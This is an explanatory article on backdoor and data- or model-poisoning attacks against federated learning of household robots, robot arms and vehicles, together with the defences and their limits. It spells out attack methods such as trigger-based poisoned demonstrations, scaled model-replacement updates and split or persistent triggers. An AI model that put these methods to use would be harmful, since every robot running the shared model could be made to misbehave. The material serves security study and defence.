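# Backdoor and poisoning attacks on federated learning of robots and other embodied agents

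## What does it mean to train robots by federated learning?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across many participants without pooling their data. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model. The server combines the clients' changes into a new shared model and sends it out for another round. Some schemes have no server, and the clients exchange models directly. In robotics, the clients are robots, homes, vehicles or company sites, and the shared model controls how a machine moves.

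Poisoning and backdoor attacks exploit the server's inability to see how clients train. A client that corrupts its own data can alter the shared model, and because every client runs that model, a fault introduced in one house can appear in all the others. The learners at risk are embodied agents, which perceive their surroundings and act in them, either in a simulator or with a physical body. An error can make such an agent take a wrong turn or drop what it is holding.

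### One round

The name and the standard algorithm come from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to train on phone users' photos and typed text without uploading either. Their method runs in rounds:

1. The server picks a random fraction *C* of the *K* clients and sends each of them the current global model.
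2. Each chosen client trains that model on its own examples. It works through them in batches of size *B*, and makes *E* passes over the whole set.
3. The client returns the retrained model or, what amounts to the same thing, the difference between the model it received and the model it now has. This difference is the update.
4. The server averages what comes back, giving more weight to clients with more data, and the next round starts from the result.

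The averaging rule goes by the name FedAvg, for federated averaging:

$$w_{t+1} \;=\; \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k} \;=\; w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the global model at round $t$, written as a list of numerical weights. $S_t$ is the set of clients chosen for the round, $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$, and $n$ is the total over the chosen clients. $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is client $k$'s model after local training, and $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$ is its update. The two forms agree because the fractions $n_k/n$ sum to one. During local training, the client updates the weights on each batch $b$ by gradient descent, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell$ measures the model's error on the batch, $\nabla \ell$ is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

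Averaging the weights of separately trained networks can work well if the networks start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of digit-recognition models, each trained on its own 600 images. Averaging two models that started from the same weights gave a much lower error on the full training set than either model alone, while averaging models that started from different random weights gave a bad model. FedAvg meets this condition because all clients start each round from the same weights. Long local training also reduces communication. FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a method in which clients send a single gradient each round.

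One client's data rarely resembles another's. McMahan and colleagues treat such non-IID data (not independent and identically distributed) as a defining property of federated learning, and FedAvg worked on it in their experiments. They also listed practical problems that they did not address, including clients that send corrupted updates, which many papers have since studied. In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) argue that non-IID data makes poisoning worse because an attacker can exploit updates that are already skewed.

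### What a robot learns from, and why owners keep it at home

Embodied agents learn mostly by imitation or by reinforcement. In imitation learning, somebody demonstrates the task and the model learns to output the action that the demonstrator took in the same situation. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning with camera images as the input and the expert's actions as the labels. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Many systems combine the two. An attacker can therefore corrupt the demonstrated actions, the rewards, or both.

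The records a household robot collects for such training may show the layout of the rooms, what the residents said to it and what they were doing at the time. Companies more often worry about trade secrets. Jimenez-Perera, Valencia Vidal and colleagues, in *Informed Federated Learning to Train a Robotic Arm Inverse Dynamic Model*, name privacy and intellectual property as the main barriers to sharing robot data. Federated learning addresses these concerns by leaving the recordings where they are, which also means the server cannot inspect them.

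### FedVLN: every house a client

The clearest household case is vision-and-language navigation (VLN), in which an agent receives an instruction such as "go down the hall and stop beside the kitchen table", looks around, and chooses one movement after another until it decides to stop. *FedVLN* (Zhou and Wang, 2022) applies federated learning to this task by treating each house as a client. The house keeps its own routes and instructions, trains a local copy of the agent, and sends only model updates to the server.

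The main data set, Room-to-Room, has 7,189 routes through 90 simulated buildings, with three human-written instructions for each route. Training uses 61 of the buildings. In each round the server picks 20% of these, about twelve, and each trains for three or five passes over its own data, depending on the model. The server then combines their updates with the FedAvg formula, plus an extra factor that scales the average. If the twelve buildings held equal amounts of data, each would contribute a twelfth of that round's change to the model.

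Zhou and Wang tested two agents, CLIP-ViL and Envdrop, the second of which learns from a mixture of imitation and reinforcement. A run counted as a success if the agent stopped within three metres of the goal. In buildings absent from training, which are the more important test, federated training kept data private with little or no loss of success. Envdrop succeeded in 47.5% of runs with federated training and 44.5% with central training, while CLIP-ViL succeeded in 53.4% and 53.6% respectively. In the houses they had trained in, the federated agents did worse by an average of 2.8 percentage points across the experiments, which Zhou and Wang attributed to the central model overfitting to those houses.

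In addition to the shared agent, the houses in FedVLN jointly train a "speaker", a model that generates an instruction for a given route, because human instructions are scarce. Each house then uses the speaker to produce extra training examples for its own agent. A corrupted speaker could in principle spoil the training data even in houses that no attacker has compromised.

In a second stage, the agent adapts to a house it has just entered, and Zhou and Wang found that sharing less of the model worked better here. The Envdrop model reached 62.4% success in the new buildings when houses shared all of it, and 67.2% when they shared only the part that processes instructions, about a quarter of the weights. The parts that handle vision and choose the action stayed local and adapted to the rooms of each house. This design should also limit what an attacker who controls one house can pass on to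 the others, because the visual module is never shared, though Zhou and Wang did not propose it for that reason. They mention only attacks that try to learn about private data, and they leave one of these, recovering data from the shared updates, to later work. Their experiments include no malicious houses.

### FLAME: robot arms

Federated training is harder for manipulation, which requires continuous, precise movement, than for navigation, which requires a choice among a few directions. *FLAME* (Bou Betran, Longhini and colleagues, 2025) is a manipulation benchmark built from more than 160,000 simulated demonstrations of four tasks: sliding a block to a target, closing a box, putting an object onto a square peg, and scooping with a spatula. Each task has 420 versions of the scene, which differ in textures, lighting, colours and camera positions, and a scripted expert provides 100 demonstrations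 in each version. Four hundred of the versions act as training clients. The local learner is a small network trained by behaviour cloning. It is far simpler than today's vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are large pretrained models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions.

Training ran for 30 rounds with 20 of the 400 clients in each, so a client took part 1.5 times on average. The arm trained with FedAvg closed the box in 84% of trials and slid the block to its target in 24%. It never completed the peg or spatula task, and neither did the arms trained with the three other aggregation rules that Bou Betran and colleagues tried. One of them, Krum, is meant to withstand malicious clients by selecting a single update instead of averaging. It did about as well as FedAvg on the box (86%) and worse on the block (10%).

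These results limit what an attack study on this benchmark could show. On two of the four tasks, the success rate is already too low for an attack to reduce it. Even on block-sliding, the success rate varied so much between rounds that a modest drop after an attack would be hard to tell from ordinary noise. Bou Betran and colleagues ran Krum without any attackers, so its block-sliding score measures the performance lost by using Krum, but not how well Krum protects against attacks.

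### Who trains this way today

FedVLN and FLAME exist only in simulators. The best-documented production system belongs to the chip maker NVIDIA, which trains parts of its driving software across borders because laws in China, the European Union and elsewhere restrict the export of sensor data. *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* reports that the system has been in production for over a year, that about 30 data scientists use it, and that it has produced a dozen released models, including detectors for traffic lights and signs and a model that predicts other road users' paths. NVIDIA says most of these models match or beat locally trained versions.

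This system is quite different from a fleet of cars that learn from one another. It has two clients, each a training facility with a huge store of data. Instead of FedAvg, it uses cyclic weight transfer, in which the server takes updates from one client at a time and passes the model to each in turn. An attacker would first have to corrupt one of the two professionally run sites, or the recordings that flow into it, which looks much harder than taking over one house among dozens. But no averaging over honest clients would dilute a bad update. Whether training at the other site would then remove the update's effect is an open question for this set-up.

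In the completed FLAIROP project, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), the automation company Festo and Canadian partners used federated learning to train industrial picking robots to grasp articles they had never handled before. According to KIT's *Machine Learning* (2023), they set up five picking stations, two at KIT and three at Festo, which sent network parameters to a central server but kept their images and grasping points local. The original plan was for Festo to pilot the system in real warehouse logistics (KIT, 2021). At the end of the project, KIT reported working stations at the two partners' own sites and was looking for companies to continue the work. Frasers Directory's *Festo completes FLAIROP international research project with Canadian, German partners* also mentions a simulation-based data set for training the robots. FLAIROP shows that federated learning works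 on physical robots at more than one site, but leaves open whether rival firms would share a model in daily operation.

Evidence for training across individual vehicles is weaker. *Cars that learn from each other to detect road hazards* describes research by the Swedish institute RISE and the driving-software developer Zenseact into how cars might train detection models together without sending images to a data centre. NVIDIA claims in its software documentation that car manufacturers use federated learning across vehicle fleets, but does not name any there. Solooki writes in *From Pilot to Production* that most federated projects in transport are still pilots and rarely reach production at fleet scale. He works for a company that sells federated learning systems, so he has some interest in describing this gap, but at least as much in pointing to successes.

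None of these cases involves robots in private homes. Researchers have simulated household robots that train by federated learning, but nobody is known to sell them, so attacks on them are, for now, attacks on simulated systems.

### What an attacker can do

Suppose sixty homes share a navigation model, as in FedVLN, and an attacker controls the robot's computer in one of them.

The attacker can tamper with the recordings. He might pick recorded routes that pass through the hallway, paste a striped umbrella into the camera images, and change the recorded action from "walk on" to "stop". The robot's software then trains normally on these examples and sends the resulting update. This is *data poisoning*, which means corrupting training examples, labels or rewards so that the trained model misbehaves. If the attacker also controls the training software, he can use *model poisoning* and write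 the update himself, for instance by scaling it up so that it outweighs the other homes' updates in the average. This gives him more freedom but requires deeper access to the machine.

The attacker can use either method to pursue different aims. In an *untargeted attack*, he simply wants the shared model to fail, so he might scramble the recorded actions until robots everywhere get lost, which their owners would notice within a day. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen *trigger* is present. If the trigger is a striped umbrella, robots in all sixty homes fetch and carry as before and pass the usual navigation tests, but a robot halts when such an umbrella comes into view. A trigger can also be a word in the instruction or a particular state of the robot.

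Researchers score a backdoor by its *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of triggered cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. If testers send the robots past the umbrella 100 times and they halt 85 times, the ASR is 85%. Interpreting the ASR requires two other rates. One is the success rate on ordinary routes, because a backdoor that ruins normal navigation is no longer hidden. The other is how often the robots halt in that spot with no umbrella there, since a clumsy robot may stop anyway. Studies also differ in what they count as a case. One may count single decisions and another whole routes, so the same robot can have two quite different ASRs.

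## Why can the server not see that a client's data is poisoned?

### What reaches the server

In each round of FedVLN, a participating house sends the server only its update and a count of the training examples behind it. The camera images, instructions, recorded actions and rewards stay in the house. Training also happens there, and the server has no record of which program the robot's computer ran or how many passes it made over the data. The house also reports its own example count, which sets its weight in the average. *Navigation as Attackers Wish?* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2022), a study that planted backdoors in a federated navigation agent, gives this lack of access as a reason why a server struggles to tell malicious clients from benign ones.

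Nobody can reliably work back from the update to the data. With plain gradient descent, client $k$'s update is the sum of all its training steps:

$$\Delta_k = -\eta \sum_{s=1}^{T} \nabla \ell\big(w^{(s)}; b_s\big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $b_s$ is the batch at step $s$, and $w^{(s)}$ is the model at that step. Each gradient is an average over the examples in its batch. If two examples have gradients of +3 and −1 for a weight, the average is +1, the same as for two examples with gradients of +1 each. With thousands of examples, many different data sets produce identical or negligibly different updates.

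*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) points to attacks that reconstruct private training data from the gradients that clients submit. An operator could in principle use the same technique to look for poison, but this would sacrifice the privacy for which the owners joined. Even if the operator recovered a picture of a hallway with a striped umbrella in it, together with the action "stop", the example would not show whether anyone in that house really stopped there. When a house trains on poisoned recordings, its update is still correct in the sense that the standard program produces exactly this update from that data.

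### Unusual houses

Homes differ, so an operator who cannot inspect the data and looks for unusual updates will also find them among honest clients. Zhang and colleagues list differences in layout, style, brightness, and the kinds and numbers of objects, and conclude that a server can hardly tell whether an unusual update comes from an attack or from an unusual house. *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (Wan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty for federated learning over wireless networks. The amount of data also affects how far an update moves from the global model. In image-classification experiments without any attacker, *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) found that clients with more examples generally moved further from the global model during local training.

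They tried filtering anyway. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and their attacker held pictures of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck". They divided the Southwest pictures between the attacker and ten honest clients, then used Krum, the rule that picks a single update, to choose among the clients. Krum never picked an update from any of the eleven. In a second experiment, one honest client held 588 extra photographs of WOW Airlines planes, all correctly labelled. Krum rejected both the attacker and this honest client, so the global model did badly on WOW planes.

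When agents are learning to navigate homes, a house with an unusual feature, such as a spiral staircase, probably has the data the shared model most needs, but its update also looks the most suspicious to the server.

### Tests without the trigger

The operator can test the finished global model, but backdoors are designed to pass such tests. One agent that Zhang and colleagues attacked completed 46.5% of ordinary test routes in unfamiliar buildings, the same as without the attack, while its attack success rate rose from 5% to 68%.

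The tests would expose the backdoor only if they contained the trigger, which only the attacker knows. Testers who thought to include umbrellas might still leave out the stripes. The "edge-case" backdoors that Wang and colleagues designed need no artificial pattern. Their triggers are natural inputs that are very rare in ordinary data, such as the Southwest planes, which appear in neither the training nor the test images of CIFAR-10. If such scenes made up one in a million of a robot's normal views, a test on 10,000 randomly chosen views would have about a 1% chance of including one. Even then, a single wrong turn in 10,000 views would look like an ordinary mistake.

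### Searching the weights

Having all the weights of the global model doesn't give the server a fast, reliable way to detect backdoors without guessing at triggers. Wang and colleagues proved that no fast method can do this for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

In their proof, Wang and colleagues give the defender more information than a real server has. The defender holds the complete network $f$, built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through), and a function $g$ that gives the right answer for every input. They define a backdoor as any input $x$, with each of its $n$ entries between 0 and 1, for which $f(x) \neq g(x)$. They show that deciding whether such an input exists is *NP-hard*, which means that a method that could always decide this quickly would also quickly solve a huge family of problems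 for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

The proof turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of $m$ clauses, each of which needs at least one of three conditions to hold ("A is true, or B is false, or C is true"). The construction runs as follows, with $\sigma(z) = \max(z, 0)$:

1. Each variable becomes an input $x_k$. One unit computes $\sigma(2x_k - 1)$, which is 1 when $x_k = 1$ and stands for "true". Another computes $\sigma(1 - 2x_k)$, which is 1 when $x_k = 0$ and stands for "false".
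2. For each clause, the network adds the three matching units and caps the sum at 1. Call the result $f_i(x)$.
3. The output is

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x) - m + 1\Big)$$

If some assignment satisfies every clause, the matching input gives $f(x) = 1$. Conversely, suppose some input makes $f$ positive. Rounding each $x_k$ to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers $f$, and at the rounded point $f$ can be positive only if all $m$ clauses hold. So $f$ is zero everywhere exactly when the clauses have no solution. Deciding whether $f$ differs anywhere from $g$, the network that always outputs zero, therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

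This is a worst-case result about networks built to be difficult. A detection method could still work well on the networks that people actually train, or on particular kinds of trigger. The definition of a backdoor is also broad enough to include every honest mistake. Any real navigation agent makes mistakes, so it has a backdoor by this definition. An operator wants to know whether somebody planted one of those mistakes, and the proof does not cover that question.

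Wang and colleagues' second result concerns methods that search for a trigger by following gradients. They describe two networks that give the same output and have zero gradient everywhere outside a small region of the input space, so a search that starts outside the region has no gradient to follow. The printed proof mistakenly places the region's border where the average input value is ½, which puts half of all uniformly random inputs inside the region. Moving the border to ¾ repairs the proof, because the chance that a random input falls in the region is then at most $e^{-n/8}$, or $e^{-384}$ for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels ($n = 3072$). But camera images are nothing like uniform noise, and trained networks are rarely flat. The result shows that undetectable backdoors of this kind can exist, but leaves open whether a backdoor learned from poisoned data would resemble them.

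Another theorem links backdoors to *adversarial examples*, which are inputs with small changes that make an otherwise good network fail. If changes no larger than $\varepsilon$ to an attacker's $N$ chosen inputs make the network give the answers he wants, he can alter the network to give those answers on the unchanged inputs, without affecting its output on the clean examples. This takes a change of at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}/\rho$ to one layer's weights, where $\rho$ measures how distinct the examples are at that layer. Ruling out backdoors would therefore require first solving adversarial examples, which nobody has done. However, the theorem holds only if the layer is at least as wide as the total number of clean and malicious examples, which is unrealistic for a large training set.

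### Secure aggregation hides the single updates too

Because updates can leak private data, many designs hide each client's update from the server. In *secure aggregation*, each client adds a random mask to its update, and the clients arrange the masks so that the server can remove them only from the total. Suppose three houses have the updates 2, 5 and −1 for some weight, and use the masks 7, −4 and −3, which add up to zero. The server receives 9, 1 and −4, which add up to the correct total of 6, but it cannot infer anything about a house's update from the number that house sent.

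Secure aggregation protects the residents' privacy, but Wang and colleagues note that it also makes it impossible for the service provider to examine individual models. Any filter that compares updates with one another needs to see them. Rules like Krum could in theory run under encryption, but Lycklama and colleagues consider the overhead of the general-purpose cryptography this would require prohibitive. The operator can still test the combined model and discard a whole round, but this doesn't show which house to exclude.

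In Zhang and colleagues' navigation experiments, the server sees each house's model separately, so the conflict between masking and filtering does not arise. A company that sold household robots on a promise of privacy would have good reason to mask the models, but it would then lose the filters that depend on seeing them individually.

### Proofs about updates that nobody can read

Cryptography partly solves this problem, because a client can prove a fact about its update without revealing the update. In RoFL, a system built by Lycklama and colleagues, each client proves that its update is not too large. The client first sends a *commitment* for each number in the update, which fixes the number without revealing it. It then attaches a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the server that the committed numbers obey a limit and reveals nothing else. The limit can apply to each number separately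 or to the length of the whole update vector. Commitments can be added together, so the server can still compute the total of the updates. If a proof fails, the server discards the update and flags the client.

The proofs take a lot of computing time and bandwidth. For an update of 262,000 numbers, producing a proof took about 155 seconds on a strong machine and around eight minutes on a weaker one. Each client uploaded 51 to 75 megabytes, roughly 50 to 70 times the plain size, and the server spent 19 to 20 seconds on each client. Checking only a random sample of the numbers cut the client's time to 9 seconds and the server's to 3. Sampling works only when the limit applies to each number separately, and it assumes that a harmful update breaks the limit in at least 0.5% of the numbers.

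Computing time and upload size grow in proportion to the size of the update. A large robot model would probably train only an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model that is otherwise fixed. If that adapter had ten million weights, then based on the figures for the strong machine, each client would need more than an hour and a half of computing and about two gigabytes of upload in every round. Sampling would shorten the computing to minutes but would hardly reduce the upload. These measurements are several years old and newer proof systems may do better, though nobody appears to have published measurements for a robot model.

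A size limit stops a single client from outweighing the others by scaling up its update, but it does much less against a patient attacker with a rare trigger. Lycklama and colleagues let one malicious client take part in every round under a size limit. A backdoor on common images stayed below 10% success throughout training. A backdoor on rare images, such as sevens written in the European style, reached 50% after 75 rounds on handwritten digits, and a similar one took 500 rounds on photographs. Attacks on common images also began to work when they added a pixel pattern, because the pattern made those images rare, just as a striped umbrella makes an image of an ordinary hallway rare.

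For these rare targets, attackers who only poisoned their data were nearly as successful as those who also manipulated the update. A client that only poisons its data follows the protocol, and every proof it sends is valid. Lycklama and colleagues consider this tolerable in practice because an attacker would need to control more than 1% of the clients to take part this steadily, which in a network of phones is a great many devices. This argument does not apply to small fleets. FedVLN trains on 61 buildings, each of which is a client, so a single building is 1.6% of the clients, and the server picks it in about one round out of five.

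*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows more general checks. The server publishes a test, which can be any calculation made of additions and multiplications, and each client proves that its hidden update passes. To do this, a client splits its update and proof into shares and gives one to each of the other clients. A small group of shares reveals nothing. The other clients check the proof jointly, with enough redundancy for the server to correct for any who lie. Only updates that pass are included in the total. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, each round took 2.4 seconds on a digit-recognition model.

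Roy Chowdhury and colleagues state precisely what the server ends up with:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\text{valid}} = \underbrace{\mathcal{U}_{H}}_{\text{all honest clients}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \,\in\, C_{\text{Valid}} \setminus C_H} u_i}_{\text{malicious clients that pass the test}}$$

The second term leaves a gap because the guarantee covers only the form of an update, so a malicious client whose update has the right form stays in. The test is public, so attackers can also tune their updates in advance to pass it. The guarantee for honest clients assumes that they always pass. In a fleet of robots working in very different homes, some honest clients may well fail, and the system would then exclude them, just as Krum excluded the client with the WOW planes.

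*EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) addresses the opposite problem by letting clients verify that the server has returned the true combined model rather than a tampered one. This matters to robot owners because the returned model will control their machines. It does not check other owners' data.

### Testing houses in groups

*FedGT* (2023) uses an idea from medical screening, where a laboratory mixes samples from several patients and tests the mixture. The method places clients in overlapping groups, and the server sees each group's combined model but no client's individual model. The method then uses the pattern of good and bad groups to work out which clients are probably malicious, and removes them.

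For example, a server could arrange twelve houses in a grid of three rows and four columns, and combine the updates in each row and in each column. If the second row and the third column both give bad models, the house where they cross is suspect. If two malicious houses are in different rows and columns, the bad rows and columns cross at four houses, and the server needs more groups or smaller ones to tell which two are malicious. Smaller groups reveal more about each house. Full secure aggregation puts every house in one group, and reducing the groups to one house each gives ordinary federated learning with no masks.

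*FedGT* reports that its method identified malicious clients on two standard image sets and a medical one, under several data-poisoning attacks. The setting was "cross-silo", with a modest number of institutions rather than many devices. Group testing needs some way to recognise a bad group, and it does not prove how any client trained. If the server tests each group on clean images, a group that contains a well-made backdoor will pass.

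### Hardware that reports which code ran

Some processors have a *trusted execution environment*, an area that the rest of the machine can neither read nor alter. In a process called *attestation*, the chip uses a key from the manufacturer to sign a fingerprint of the program loaded there, and a remote server checks the signature. If a robot's computer trained inside such an area, the server would know that the agreed program had produced the update. An attacker could not write an update by hand or claim more examples than the program had processed without breaking the chip's protection, which researchers have done with some designs.

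Attestation covers the program but not what goes into it. Suppose a house supplied everything at once: attestation, a proof of size and a masked update. Together these would establish that

$$\text{there is some data set } D \text{ with } \Delta_k = \text{Train}(w_t, D) \text{ and } \lVert \Delta_k \rVert \le B$$

where $B$ is the size limit. A poisoned $D$ satisfies this as well as an honest one. The attacker hands his doctored umbrella recordings to the official program, which trains on them faithfully. Rewards are no safer, because to the program a reward is one more number in a file.

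The robot's camera could also sign each picture as it takes it. That would expose the pasted umbrella, but the attacker could put a real one in the hallway, drive the robot up to it by remote control, press stop, and repeat this fifty times. Every image would then be genuine, and every label would record what the demonstrator did.

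## How can a few clients change the model that every robot runs?

### One bad update in an average

In a round of twelve houses with equal amounts of data, each house supplies a twelfth of the change to the shared model. Suppose a single weight in the network links the sight of a striped umbrella to the action "stop". Training in one malicious house raises that weight by 1.00, while the other eleven houses leave it alone. The server computes

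$$\frac{1.00 + 11 \times 0}{12} \approx 0.083$$

and every robot receives a model in which the weight is 0.083 higher. That probably won't stop a robot, but the next round starts from the raised value.

Whether the change lasts depends on the honest houses. Their training corrects errors on their own recordings, none of which contains a striped umbrella, so it does little directly to undo the change. It can still weaken the change, because each weight in a real network serves many purposes, and training on ordinary hallways will shift the changed weights a little.

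A simplified calculation shows how push and pull balance. Say that training in a malicious house always brings the weight $w$ up to 1, that training in an honest house pulls it back by a fraction $r$ of its current value, and that malicious houses supply a share $p$ of the average. In each round the weight then changes by

$$p\,(1-w) \;-\; (1-p)\,r\,w$$

and it settles where this is zero:

$$w = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,r}$$

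With one attacker among twelve clients in every round, the weight settles at 0.90 if the pull is 1% and at 0.48 if it is 10%. If honest houses had plenty of striped umbrellas and their updates undid the whole change each round, the weight would stay at 0.08. Once the attacker leaves, the weight takes 69 rounds to halve with a pull of 1% and about seven with a pull of 10%. In real networks, a behaviour depends on many weights at once, but the published attacks can mostly be understood as ways to raise $p$ or lower $r$.

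### How often the attacker gets a turn

The server draws a new random set of clients each round, so an attacker cannot choose when to take part. The number of malicious clients in a round follows the hypergeometric distribution, as Sun, Kairouz and colleagues noted in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). The same distribution describes the number of aces in a hand of cards, which is also drawn without replacement.

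Take the 61 training buildings of FedVLN, with twelve drawn per round, and suppose five are malicious. The expected number of malicious houses in a round is $12 \times 5/61 = 0.98$. The chance that a round has none is the chance that all five fall among the 49 houses left out:

$$\frac{49}{61}\cdot\frac{48}{60}\cdot\frac{47}{59}\cdot\frac{46}{58}\cdot\frac{45}{57} \approx 0.32$$

About 68% of rounds include at least one of the five malicious houses, and about 25% include two or more. Over many rounds, the five supply 8.2% of the average update, almost as much as a single attacker would by taking part in every round.

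If the pull is 1%, even a single malicious house, with 1.6% of the average, eventually brings the weight to about 0.62. A lone attacker would have less effect in the short training runs of the robot-arm benchmark FLAME. It would get only one or two turns, with its update diluted twentyfold each time, so poisoned data alone would hardly move the model.

### Model replacement

An attacker who also controls the training software can scale up his update before sending it. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can replace the shared model with one close to the attacker's own, and named the attack *model replacement*.

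The attacker first trains a model $w^*$ that does the ordinary task well and also contains the backdoor. With twelve equal clients, he then sends twelve times the difference between that model and the current one. Averaging divides by twelve, which leaves

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{12}\Big(12\,(w^* - w_t) + \sum_{k \neq 1}\Delta_k\Big) = w^* + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{k \neq 1}\Delta_k$$

Late in training, the honest updates are small and point in different directions, so their sum is close to zero and the new global model is almost identical to the attacker's.

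Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs, with 100 clients and ten drawn per round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or stood in front of a striped wall. After a single malicious update, the model did so almost every time, and its accuracy on other pictures did not drop. A single update made only by training on poisoned data failed to plant the backdoor.

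When attackers could take part repeatedly, one who replaced the model did as well with 1% of the clients as one who poisoned data did with 20%. In a fleet of 61 houses, an attacker who needed 20% would have to control about twelve houses. However, the server in this experiment applied only a hundredth of each update, whereas FedAvg with ten clients would apply a tenth, so poisoned data had less chance to build up over the 100 rounds.

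The gap was wider for a model that predicts the next word on a phone, though Bagdasaryan and colleagues give inconsistent figures for it. In the introduction, they compare 8 malicious clients with the 400 out of 80,000 (0.5%) needed for data poisoning. In the results, they say data poisoning needs 2.5%, or about 2,000 clients.

To show why this matters, they give the example of an attacker who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Using adversarial examples, he would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards. A backdoor in the shared model would make every car running it misread the unaltered advertisement.

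Model replacement is easy to stop with a limit on update size because it relies on a greatly enlarged update. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, a 2026 defence paper, describes model replacement as effective but less realistic than slow poisoning over many rounds, which needs no privileged access. But when only one client attacks, later training may gradually erase the backdoor, according to the same paper.

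### How long a backdoor lasts

This erasure, known as *catastrophic forgetting*, happens because honest clients keep changing the weights that store the backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars were more similar to the honest clients' own pictures, so training on those pictures overwrote the backdoor sooner. Word-prediction backdoors also faded faster when triggered by a common phrase than by an unusual one, but even a fairly poor backdoor remained effective for more than 20 rounds after a single malicious update.

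Timing also strongly affected how long backdoors lasted. Those planted very early disappeared quickly, because the model was still learning the basics and changed a great deal in every round. Those planted when the model was close to its final form tended to last a long time. A fleet that keeps learning in service, instead of ending training, therefore gives attackers more chances to plant backdoors at the stage when they last longest.

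The edge-case backdoors of Wang and colleagues exploit the same effect by using triggers that almost never occur in ordinary data. If no honest client has anything like the trigger, $r$ is close to zero. Many everyday objects could be such triggers for home robots, because a robot may have thousands of pictures of its own hallway but none of a particular umbrella, toy or delivery box.

An attacker can also choose where in the network to store the backdoor. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) restricted the attack to weights that change little during training, expecting that honest clients would not change them much afterwards. This added one line of code to existing attacks. Across ten language and vision tasks, it could double how long the best existing backdoors lasted after the attacker stopped. None of the tasks involved an agent that acts, so we don't know how long such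 a backdoor would last in a navigation model.

### Splitting the trigger among several houses

In the *distributed backdoor attack* (DBA), which Xie and colleagues proposed, the attacker splits the trigger among several malicious clients. Clients in four houses might each paste a different panel of the striped umbrella into their recordings, always with the action "stop". No client trains on the whole umbrella, but the shared model learns from all four panels, and a robot that sees them together halts. According to the 2023 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, DBA succeeds more often and is harder to detect than an attack in which every malicious client uses the same trigger.

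Later papers describe limits of DBA. *SADBA*, a 2025 conference paper by Feng, Lai and colleagues, says that DBA raises the attack's success rate only briefly after the poisoning. *Unveiling Hidden Threats* (2025) says that splitting the trigger weakens the attack, and that attackers who compensate with more poisoned examples produce anomalies that show in the combined updates.

*Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) tries to make the effect last by training clients on combinations of pieces as well as single ones, so that the model learns how the pieces fit together. Each single piece or combination needs its own client. Four pieces give 14 of these, excluding the full set, and nine give 510. In a fleet of 61 houses, an attacker would therefore need almost a quarter of the houses for four pieces and could not use nine at all.

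Feng and colleagues remove this requirement by spreading a sample of the combinations over however many clients the attacker has. With nine pieces, they report needing up to 98.2% fewer malicious clients, which matches a drop from 510 to nine. On three standard image datasets, they report an average increase of 29.7% in attack success rate with a 14.3% lower share of malicious clients. The images are at most 32 pixels wide and the triggers are blocks of pixels, which are very different from an umbrella that a moving robot sees from changing angles.

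It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from splitting the trigger. An attacker who cuts it into four pieces also uses four clients, and averaging gives four malicious houses four times the influence of one, even if they all use the whole umbrella. *SoK* (2026), a review of distributed backdoors, tries to separate the effect of splitting the trigger from the effect of using more clients.

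### How many compromised clients are realistic?

Sun and colleagues doubted that backdoors were as serious a threat as early results suggested. They trained a model on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, treating each person as a client and drawing 30 clients per round. The attacker tried to make the model read certain writers' sevens as ones. Unlike in earlier experiments, honest clients could also have those sevens, correctly labelled. The attack depended heavily on the number of malicious clients and weakened when they made up less than 1% of the total. Targeting more writers at once also made the attack harder. Limiting the size of each update and adding a little random noise weakened it further, with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

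Limiting the size of clients' updates was less effective when the test was repeated on text. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), three backdoors in a model of Reddit comments still worked 60 to 70% of the time despite the limit, and one in a model of tweets worked 43% of the time.

Wang and colleagues replied in 2020 with a paper subtitled *Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning*. They planted edge-case backdoors in models for image classification, character recognition, text prediction and sentiment analysis, though the attacks needed careful tuning. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they tested different conditions. Honest clients in Sun and colleagues' experiments had examples that corrected the backdoor, while Wang and colleagues chose triggers for which few such examples exist. A backdoor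 in home robots would therefore be more likely to survive if its trigger were rare in other people's homes.

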